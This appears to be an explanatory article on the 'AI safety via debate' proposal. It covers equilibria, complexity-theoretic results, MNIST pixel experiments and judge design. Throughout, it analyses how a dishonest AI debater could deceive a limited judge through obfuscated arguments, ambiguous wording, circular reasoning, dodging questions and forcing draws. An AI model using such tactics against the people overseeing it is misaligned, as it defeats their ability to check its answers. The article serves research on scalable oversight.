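# Debate games with a limited judge: what adversaries do at equilibrium and whether the answers converge to the truth

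## The debate game, the judge's limited view and what equilibrium means

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed way to supervise an AI system whose answers a person cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over a question before a judge, whose verdict determines each system's reward. The judge is weaker than the systems. It may be slower, less informed, or able to read only a small part of what they know. Proponents hope that a false answer will still lose, because the opponent, which gains if that answer loses, will find the flaw and show it to the judge. Whether this happens depends on the rules of the game. Researchers can use game theory to work it out. They specify each player's possible actions and rewards, find the equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own), and check whether the resulting answers are true.

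### Why debate was proposed, and how a game runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address the limits of human supervision. A person can teach a system some tasks by demonstrating them. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to recognise when done well. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticism might be mistaken in a way the person misses, and so might the objection to that criticism. In debate, the two sides keep objecting until the remaining dispute is small enough for the person to decide.

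In the simplest version, two systems, called debaters, both see the question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript, which is everything said in the debate that the judge may look at, and names a winner. Each debater earns reward by getting the judge to accept its answer over its opponent's, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. People need the debates only for training, since afterwards the system can just state its answer.

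The standard example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who heard nothing more would pick it. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, thinking that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels confident, since the judge may have felt quite sure after Bob's first answer. Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii partway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

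So a debate follows one line of argument out of many. Irving and colleagues think that this line can represent the rest when both debaters are strong, because Bob would have used a better refutation of Alaska if one existed. They support this with an analogy to complexity theory, but the proposal depends on a claim they call empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that claim is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth at every equilibrium, and that training can find something close to such an equilibrium.

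### What the judge and the debaters cannot do

Every version of the debate game limits the judge in some way, because a judge who could check everything would not need a debate, but the limits differ a good deal. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a person who can follow only three at a time. They also suggest a game about a Wikipedia page hidden from the judge, with a limit of one word, and a game about a hidden photograph in which each debater may reveal one pixel. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the judge saw four or six pixels.

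Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this kind of limit into a formal model. Their judge can consider 2N facts, N from each debater, and in one variant each statement reveals only one binary digit of a fact. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge inspects but do not limit the length of the transcript, so a debater can write out an enormous computation while the judge looks up the one step that the opponent disputes.

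Theoretical work usually limits the judge's computing time too, letting it grow only polynomially with the size of the question (as some fixed power of it). It may also limit the number of questions the protocol puts to a human.

Experimenters have mostly limited the judge more crudely, by withholding a document. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive empirical findings on debate come from settings where the judge cannot see the reference material, which is an artificial barrier. Irving and colleagues used debaters who know more than the judge because they could not easily find debaters who think better. But lacking a document is different from having it and being unable to follow it, so success in one setting is only weak evidence about the other.

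Debaters may have limits too. The 2018 analysis gave them unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory exists because real systems don't have it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent fails to find the flaw, even when both sides know there is one. Debaters can also lack information that the judge has. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a debate about which restaurant suits the judge, where the debaters may know only some of the judge's tastes.

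### A prize for winning, or a payment for each swing

Most debate games pay a prize for winning, and the prize is zero-sum: the two rewards always add up to zero. It need not be all or nothing. Kovařík and Carey let each debater name a number between 0 and 1, say the degree to which a claim is true, and pay according to how close the judge ends up. If the debaters answer a₁ and a₂ and the judge's final belief is b, debater 1 receives

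|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Suppose debater 1 said 0.9, debater 2 said 0.3, and the judge finishes at 0.7. Debater 1 earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and debater 2 loses 0.2.

Irving and colleagues gave a reason to prefer a graded score to a simple win or loss. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind should gamble, for example by making a misleading statement, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. A graded score penalises gambles that make the average result worse.

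Other games reward a model simply for changing the judge's mind. In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, one model forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then produces a statement meant to move the person's view as far as possible from the forecast. The two repeat this until the forecasts stop changing. The second model is an adversary in a stronger sense than a debater, because it has no answer of its own to defend.

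A made-up debate shows how much the two incentives can differ. The judge's belief in a claim starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9, then 0.4, then 0.8 over three statements. A reward based on the final belief depends only on the 0.8. The swings, or sizes of the individual changes, are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. An adversary rewarded for all of them would score 1.3, whereas one honest statement that moved the judge straight from 0.5 to 0.8 would have scored 0.3. Rewarding swings therefore gives the adversary a reason to keep the judge's belief easy to change. The predictor limits this, because a forecast that already allows for the coming argument leaves a smaller gap to exploit.

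Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their design that nobody is rewarded for fooling the human. Both debaters can choose the true answer, whereas an adversary rewarded for how far it moves the judge doesn't have that option, though it may well find that true statements move the judge furthest.

### Equilibrium, and a game without a fixed one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Some games have no Nash equilibrium if players can't randomize between actions. The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The Matcher wins if the faces agree, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. The table gives the Matcher's payoff first.

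| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the top left cell, both players choose heads. The Mismatcher would rather have played tails, which leads to the top right. There the Matcher would rather have played tails too, which leads to the bottom right, where the Mismatcher would rather have played heads. In every cell one player would do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

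The players can also use mixed strategies, which pick among actions with set probabilities. If the Mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the Matcher expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If these payoffs differ, the Matcher should always play the better face, but then the Mismatcher can win by always showing the other one. At equilibrium the payoffs must therefore be equal, which requires q = 1/2. The same calculation with the Mismatcher's payoffs shows that the Matcher must also play heads with probability 1/2, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

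Each player then expects to earn 0, which is the value of the game. In any two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. Kovařík and Carey use this to simplify debate. A debater choosing its opening answer can treat the whole argument that follows as one number, the value of that argument when both sides play it well.

A debate can contain something like a game of matching pennies. Suppose a false claim rests on two subclaims, and the liar can hide the error in either, but the opponent has time to challenge only one. If the opponent can't tell by inspection which subclaim is flawed, both players should choose unpredictably, since the opponent wants to challenge the flawed subclaim and the liar wants to prevent that. This problem disappears in a finite debate where the players speak in turn and nothing is hidden, because working backwards from the last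 statement gives a best fixed move at every point. Players may need to randomize when they choose simultaneously or when one of them cannot see something that matters. Irving and colleagues add that a debater of limited capacity may play even a game with nothing hidden as though part of it were.

A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other player does, which is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium requires. Matching pennies has no dominant strategy, since heads is the Matcher's best choice only against heads. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that following the rules of their protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for each debater. Against any opponent, a debater can always win this way when defending a true claim, and wins with overwhelming probability when attacking a false one.

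In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, expecting the follower to see it and pick its best reply. A Matcher who openly committed to heads would lose every round of matching pennies, while one who openly committed to tossing a fair coin would break even. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a guarantee of this type. For any dishonest strategy the leading debater adopts, some reply wins on average, but which reply wins depends on the strategy. They construct the reply by playing the leader repeatedly against itself, which works only once the leader's strategy is fixed.

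Li and colleagues consider the Stackelberg guarantee the much weaker of the two and say that training for a dominant strategy is more stable in practice. That is plausible, because a debater with a dominant strategy never has to adapt as its opponent's strategy changes. But they only prove results about the game and do not measure training.

### Existence, truth, settling and training

Four questions about a debate game are more or less independent: whether an equilibrium exists, whether the answer at equilibrium is right, whether the judge's view settles as the statements come in, and whether training brings the debaters to the equilibrium.

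Existence is the least demanding of these. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, so the question is usually whether one exists in fixed strategies. It is harder to ensure that equilibria yield true answers. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting when every equilibrium yields the correct answer, or ε-truth-promoting when every equilibrium yields an answer within ε of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. The word "every" matters in both definitions because training could just as well end at a dishonest equilibrium even if an honest one exists.

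An equilibrium can be stable and still give the wrong answer, as in this smallest version of a construction by Kovařík and Carey. Two lamps in a room are both on. The debaters can see them, but the judge cannot and thinks each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. The question is whether exactly one lamp is on, and the true answer is no, or 0. Each debater may reveal one true fact, about a lamp or about anything else, such as the colour of the wall.

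The judge learns nothing about the answer from one lamp, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the states of both are known. Suppose Alice answers 0, which is the truth, and Bob answers 1/2. Alice can reveal only one lamp, and Bob talks about the wall instead of revealing the other. The judge's belief therefore ends at 1/2, and under the payment formula above Alice receives |1/2 − 1/2| − |1/2 − 0| = −1/2. She would have received 0 by answering 1/2. When both answer 1/2, neither gains by changing their answer, and 1/2 is the only optimal answer. It is wrong by 1/2, which on a yes-or-no question means that the judge has learned nothing.

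If each debater could reveal two facts, Alice could show both lamps herself and the true answer would win. The example also works only if the judge infers nothing from Bob's change of subject. Kovařík and Carey assume that their judge ignores the strategic choice of evidence in this way.

A debate has settled when the judge's answer, or the forecast of it, stops changing as statements are added. Irving and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement. They write that if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, the model is not working, and that one can test for this by asking judges for their opinion at several points. The test can detect debates that stopped too early, but not the failure in the lamp game, where the judge's belief never moves and the debate settles on a wrong answer.

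Convergence in training happens across many debates rather than within one, when the players' strategies stop changing as learning continues. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training sometimes prevents such cycles. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that nothing guarantees debate will reach optimal play or correct statements.

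Learning theory gives a partial answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier models in which the debaters repeatedly play one fixed game using "no-regret" methods, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. Their average play over time converges to an equilibrium, but their play at any given moment may not. In matching pennies, for example, players who keep switching to the best reply go round the four cells of the table forever. Each shows heads half the time over a full circuit, as at equilibrium, but at any moment each is showing one particular face and one of them is about to switch. A developer who deploys the latest version of a debater gets the strategy from one point in the cycle rather than the average strategy.

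Lechner and colleagues also object that these models assume the equilibrium answer is correct and never require the debaters to learn how the judge decides. In their own model, the debaters know only a class of rules the judge might be using, and they get a single verdict from each debate on a new question. The debaters may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases opposed debaters cannot learn the true answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

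An unreliable judge can greatly increase the debaters' mistakes, even when they cooperate. For any constant d greater than 1, there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but where k wrong verdicts make every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A judge who errs in one debate out of a hundred could therefore leave the debaters wrong far more often than that, however long they train.

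## Adding a long list of numbers with a short transcript

Suppose now that the judge never makes a mistake but can do very little. Given two numbers and a stated sum, the judge can tell whether the sum is right, and has time to do this once. The debaters must say what these eight numbers add up to:

7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 10

The total is 68. Finding it takes seven additions, but the judge can do only one. A false total can still lose the debate if the rules force the debaters to narrow their disagreement to a single addition.

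### Tracing a lie to one addition

Alice says the total is 68 and Bob says it is 70. Each debater must back up their total by stating the sums of the two halves of the list, or forfeit. The opponent then picks a half to dispute, and the process repeats with that half.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 33 + 35 = 68 | 33 + 37 = 70 |
| 14, 3, 8, 10 | 17 + 18 = 35 | 19 + 18 = 37 |
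| 14, 3 | 17 | 19 |

Bob agrees with Alice about the first four numbers, so to reach a total of 70 he has to claim that the last four add up to 37. Alice disputes that half. Bob then agrees that 8 and 10 make 18, which commits him to saying that 14 and 3 make 19. The judge adds 14 and 3, gets 17, and Bob loses the debate.

Bob could have put the error somewhere else. If he had claimed 34 and 36 for the two halves, both would have been false and Alice could have challenged either. If he had given the true subtotals, 33 and 35, and still claimed a total of 70, she would have asked the judge to check that addition. But he can't make every step true, because true subtotals correctly added give the true total. So Alice can always find a false step, and each choice she makes halves the part of the list where it can be. Bob can challenge her total in the same way, but all her subtotals are true,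 so the judge will find the final addition correct whichever half he picks.

Two choices narrow eight numbers to a pair. A list of N numbers, where N is a power of 2, takes log₂ N − 1 choices. That is nine for 1,024 numbers and nineteen for 1,048,576. Each exchange adds a few subtotals to the transcript, so the transcript's length grows with log N. Even for the longer list, the judge does one addition instead of more than a million. In market making, the adversary would have to go through the whole list, unless the judge is allowed to rely on the predictor's forecasts for shorter lists.

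A win scores +1, a loss −1, and two identical totals 0. A debater who gives the true total and argues honestly beats any false total and ties with a true one, so it never scores below 0. Since the game is zero-sum and symmetric, its value is 0, and each debater averages 0 at any equilibrium. If Bob gave a false total part of the time, Alice could average more than 0 by playing honestly, so they would not be at an equilibrium. Both debaters therefore give the true total at every equilibrium, and the debate is truth-promoting.

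The judge never works out the total, though, and 14 + 3 being 17 is almost no evidence about whether eight numbers add up to 68. The judge relies on the rule that whoever made the false claim at the end loses the whole debate, and on the debaters' skill at steering towards such a claim.

### What debate can decide, compared with direct judging

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ, where the list is too long to write down. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and the best exact method they cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, or 10¹⁵. Alice states the count for the whole range and for the lower half, and the count for the upper half follows by subtraction. Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After a hundred halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime, which a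 computer can do quickly. If Alice gave the true count at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

The method also works for a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this only works if the simulation is deterministic.

Complexity theory offers a way to say how far such debates reach. It sorts yes-or-no questions into classes according to the resources needed to answer them:

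- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. An example is whether some route through 200 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Anyone who has such a route can add up its length.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Trying every line of play takes exponential time, but the computer only has to remember the line it is on.

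Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each extra statement lets the debate settle a more complicated kind of question.

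| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) = 1 | P |
| one, by Alice | there is an x with H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| two, by Alice and then Bob | there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many, taking turns | Alice has a winning move at each turn whatever Bob replies | PSPACE |

With one statement, a system gives an answer and its evidence, and the judge checks them. This is direct judging, and it can solve the problems in NP. Once Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, but the judge only has to read the one Bob chose. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

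Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner under optimal play by trying every possible statement in turn and backtracking, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give this argument in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, though the judge doesn't, and Bob has to know which half of a false count is wrong. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect trainable systems to answer every question in PSPACE. They take the results to show that supervision need not limit such a system. If the debaters are limited too, a liar can use the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues described in 2025.

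### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript. In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how much of it the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, for the correct debater to be able to force a win.

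The eight numbers show how they save on reading. Bob could write out all seven of his additions at once:

7 + 12 = 19, 5 + 9 = 14, 14 + 3 = 19, 8 + 10 = 18, 19 + 14 = 33, 19 + 18 = 37, 33 + 37 = 70

Alice then points to the third step, and the judge checks only that step. The transcript now grows in proportion to N instead of log N, but the debate takes only one exchange, and the judge has to read only Alice's pointer and the step it leads to.

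Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to any computation written as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. The debater who claims that the answer is 0 writes down the value of every gate. The debater who claims 1 points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if its stated value is 1. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log s bits for the pointer (all logarithms here are to base 2) and three more for the gate's stated value and its two inputs. The judge therefore needs at most log(s) + 3 bits, or 13 for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

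This works for the same reason as the addition game. If the answer is 1, nobody can write down gate values that are all consistent and end in 0. If the answer is 0, the first debater can write down the true values, and the second has no inconsistent gate to point to.

There is also a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has one possible position for the first bit, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. An input bit that the judge never reads in any of these debates can't affect which side can force a win, so a function that depends on all n bits of its input needs more than log n queries. Letting the judge choose at random barely helps, since a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3.

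The main theorem is that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer an extra string of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length.

To show that log n queries are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with the ordinary debate for a PSPACE problem. One debater then writes out the judge's computation on the finished transcript, and the other points to a faulty step. The judge's circuit has polynomial size, so the judge can read the location of that step with a constant times log n queries.

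The converse relies on the fact that a judge who makes so few queries can only ever look at polynomially many places. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never reads, which shortens the transcript to polynomial length. The helping string can then be a polynomial-size table that lists what the judge does in every case. The result is an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic as a general figure. The logarithm of a million is about 20, but this is the minimum for a function that depends on all those bits. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that the debaters have to write out. It is 23 queries for a million gates and about 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 if the judge's circuit has n³ gates, where n is the input length,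 though 63 bits is still very little to read.

It will be hard to prove that any efficiently solvable problem needs many more queries than the minimum. If such a problem needed log n + 6 queries, the circuit bound would give log n + 6 ≤ log s + 3, so every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n gates.

### What the judge must still get right

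In these protocols the judge copies a location, looks up a few bits there and checks one step. The judge must rule against the debater who made a false step, even if that debater's answer still seems more likely. The judge also needs an input that nobody can fake, which in the addition game is the list itself. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

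A harder requirement is that the judge's standard must be a circuit that everyone knows. Such a circuit is known for arithmetic, but nobody can write down the one by which a person decides whether medical advice is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges without a known circuit as an open problem, along with debates that ask a person about human values and debaters with limited computing power. They also don't know whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

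The judge must also understand the disputed step without the rest of the argument, which is harder when the step is expressed in words rather than numbers. Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics questions. In free-form debates, the dishonest player often dodged questions and kept the discussion away from the weak part of the argument, so the researchers added rounds that focused on one subclaim at a time, much like the halving in the addition game. The dishonest player then exploited ambiguous wording.

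They illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20, which is eight. The liar says nine, including five up to 10, when there are only four. When challenged, the liar says that two of those five lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, this is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the liar has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, the count is wrong. A liar who can leave the wording ambiguous will choose whichever reading suits the challenge.

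To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let the honest debater question a copy of the liar from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what the challenge will be. In their example, the copy says the range means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the way the liar combined the two groups. With this kind of questioning, formal debates can solve problems in NEXP, a class whose problems have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. But Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater must be unpredictable to its opponent's copy while coordinating with its own copy.

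### When nobody has a reason to believe the subtotals

The equilibrium argument assumes that at least one debater can add, but early in training neither can. Suppose Alice says 66 and Bob says 70, and she catches him claiming 14 + 3 = 19. This refutes his argument but gives the judge no reason to believe her total, which is also wrong. If the judge rules for the more plausible total, the error will barely affect the ruling, so Alice gets little reward for catching it. Neither debater has much reason to state subtotals, since the judge has no reason to believe them and the opponent can attack each one.

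A judge who only reports an honest opinion has the opposite problem late in training. By then the judge knows that the debater who answers first is usually right, so it will assume that any objection from the second debater is probably a lie. The first debater might then win with a bare assertion, and it would not be penalized if it began to lie.

One reply is to give the judge a fixed rule that depends on how many steps are left. When no steps are left, the judge accepts only statements that seem right without further support, because otherwise the last speaker could assert anything. When steps remain, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended each unchallenged statement in a debate one step shorter. Under this rule, a debater who gives subtotals beats one who gives none and doesn't challenge the opponent's.

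The assumption is false at the start of training, as acknowledged in the reply, but it can become true in stages. The judge can check sums of two numbers directly, so the debaters learn to get those right. They can then win debates about four numbers by citing correct sums of pairs, and later debates about eight. It is still unclear how much the judge should infer, at each length, from the lack of a challenge to a claim.

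Barnes and colleagues used blunter rules, under which the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so anyone caught in a lie loses. They argue that this is enough to make optimal play honest as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy, because at the optimum it doesn't matter how the judge rules between two liars. It does matter during training. They acknowledge that a signal that rewards only complete honesty may not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest, and early in training there may be no completely honest debater to reward. The addition game has a good equilibrium under these rules, but that doesn't show that learners who start with random totals will reach it.

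### Arguments that go round in circles

Halving always produces a shorter list, so a debate about addition has to end. Most arguments have no such guarantee. If the rules didn't require halving, Bob could defend his false total like this:

- The eight numbers add up to 70, because the first seven add up to 60 and the last one is 10.
- The first seven add up to 60, because all eight add up to 70 and the last one is 10.

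Both calculations are correct, and the judge could check either one. But Bob never reduces his claim to two numbers on the list, and the first seven actually add up to 58. Alice can easily expose a loop this short by pointing out that he has used his conclusion to support itself. If the loop has a thousand steps and the transcript has room for twenty, the judge sees only a series of claims, each with a reason behind it. An argument that goes on forever without repeating itself looks much the same to the judge.

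Defenders of debate hope that such an argument would end in a draw, since neither side can refute the other. They also hope that short debates can settle most of the questions people care about. The honest debater might also win by saying early on that there isn't enough time to decide the dispute.

A more specific proposal is to deduct points from a debater for each subclaim it pursues. The judge doesn't trust a disputed claim by default, and a debater who wants to establish one wins by reaching something the judge can check. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the deduction is 0.1 per step. If Bob disputes Alice's total for the eight numbers, she halves the list twice, reaches a pair and wins, for a net score of 0.8. If Bob follows his loop for five steps and runs out of time, he loses and ends up with −1.5, so he would do better not to start.

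Under the proposal, Alice doesn't need to follow Bob's loop, so she isn't penalized for exposing a fault that is his. She states her own answer and leaves Bob to take the penalty for defending his. If he won't, the judge has no reason to believe him.

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the nineteen halvings for a list of about a million numbers would reduce Alice's payoff by 1.9. That is more than the win is worth, so she would give up on a correct total. She would defend it only if the penalty were less than 1/19 per step, or about 0.05.

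If the true answer has no argument short enough to fit in the debate, Alice can't support hers either, and the debate ends in a draw. Barnes and colleagues list forced draws among the unsolved problems with their own rules, since a dishonest debater might cause one by stalling or confusing the debate. On such questions a lie scores as well as the truth, so debaters may give either at equilibrium. The judge can treat a draw as undecided, but after training the system answers without a debate, so a user who asks such a question sees only the answer.

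## Judging from a few revealed facts

In the addition game, Alice could give one subtotal for four numbers, and the judge accepted it unless Bob objected. The judge has a harder job if the debaters can only reveal individual facts, because it has to estimate the answer from a few facts, and each debater will pick the ones that help its own side. Irving and colleagues tried a game of this kind in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits, and Kovařík and Carey analysed an abstract version a year later.

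### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, in white on black. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. Irving and colleagues trained it to guess the digit from the positions and brightness of six non-black pixels picked at random. After 30,000 batches of 128 pictures, it guessed right 59.4% of the time. Another judge, trained on four pixels for 50,000 batches, reached 48.2%.

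They then stopped training the judge and let two players choose the pixels. Both players saw the whole picture. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each named its digit at the start. The players took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had six, and neither could misreport a pixel. The judge scored all ten digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won, regardless of the other eight scores.

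In their announcement of the proposal, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the liar claims that a picture of a 5 shows a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, since a 6 has that curve too. The honest player replies with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge decides on 5. Irving and colleagues suggest that honesty tends to win because a picture usually contains more pixels that point clearly to the right digit than to a wrong one.

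The players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many continuations and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. Before each move, the program played 10,000 continuations to the end and had the judge score the resulting pixels. For every picture, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the picture if any of the nine succeeded. Because the search is partly random, a liar with nine attempts may win by luck, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's result with six pixels would have been 87.7% instead of 88.9%.

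| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, answers fixed in advance | Honest wins, liar free to change its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the games without a fixed answer, the liar won if the judge rated any wrong digit the most likely of the ten. The liar could start by revealing pixels that suggested a 3, then switch to an 8 when the honest player's pixels made a 3 look unlikely. This freedom lowered the honest player's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. In the vacation debate, the rule against switching to Hawaii partway through prevents the same tactic.

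With fixed answers, most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the ban on revealing black pixels probably caused this. It stopped an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

### A fixed judge and no trained debaters

The experiment shows that the truth is usually the better side to argue before this judge, but not that debaters would learn to argue for it, because the players didn't learn. The program ran a new search for every picture and could query the judge network without limit. Irving and colleagues present this as the limiting case of debaters that generalise perfectly. They also assigned the honest and dishonest roles, reasoning that if the honest player beats every lie, a player who could choose would choose the truth.

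They kept the judge fixed because training it during the debates would have required the correct digits, which debate is meant to do without. But with a fixed judge and players that only search, no strategy changes over time, so the results don't show whether training would converge. Kovařík and Carey mention later work by Kovařík that used debate to train an image classifier. The classifier proposed a digit and learned from its guess only if the guess won a debate, but the debaters still found their pixels by search.

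It is also unclear how much of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% came from having an opponent. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a re-run with more comparisons. The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells, showed the judge four of them, and calculated the players' best moves exactly. In their debates with a fixed judge, the first player names an answer, and the opponent only tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. In "consultancy", a single advocate names an answer and picks all four cells.

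They also averaged the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 ways of choosing four cells, so nobody chose the evidence. The table gives each method's accuracy on digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For debate and the single advocate, accuracy is how often the answer named at the start was right.

| Pictures | Four random cells | Average over all choices of cells | Single advocate | Debate | Classifier that sees the whole picture |
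|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |

Debate beats the single advocate on all three, but it barely beats the average on digits and clothing, and it does worse than the average on photographs. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly keeps the first player away from the rare selections of cells that fool the judge. A judge who can see only four cells couldn't compute the average, so the average isn't a substitute for debate, but it does show that most of the pixels in these pictures already point to the right answer. The experimenters note that random lines from a book, by contrast, would rarely help anyone answer a question about it.

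In another set of runs, the judge kept learning from the cells that the players chose and could also see which answer the first player had named. On MNIST, the single advocate reached 94.4%, while the forms of debate scored between 88.3% and 94.1%. So the opponent no longer helped once the judge had adapted to the players' selected evidence. These judges were small networks, and the experimenters don't rule out that larger ones could make better use of an opponent.

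*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the 2018 experiment as the first in a line of studies in which the judge lacks decisive evidence. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when researchers moved on to mathematics, coding and logic.

### Where the best answers lie

Kovařík and Carey based their "feature debate" on the digit game. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, much as a picture is a list of pixels. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, a random draw decides who begins, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

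Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater misstated a feature, the opponent could point to it and the judge could impose a penalty, which would make lying a bad move.

The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, discards the worlds that don't fit the revealed features, and reports the average of f over the rest:

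f̂ = E[ f | revealed features ]

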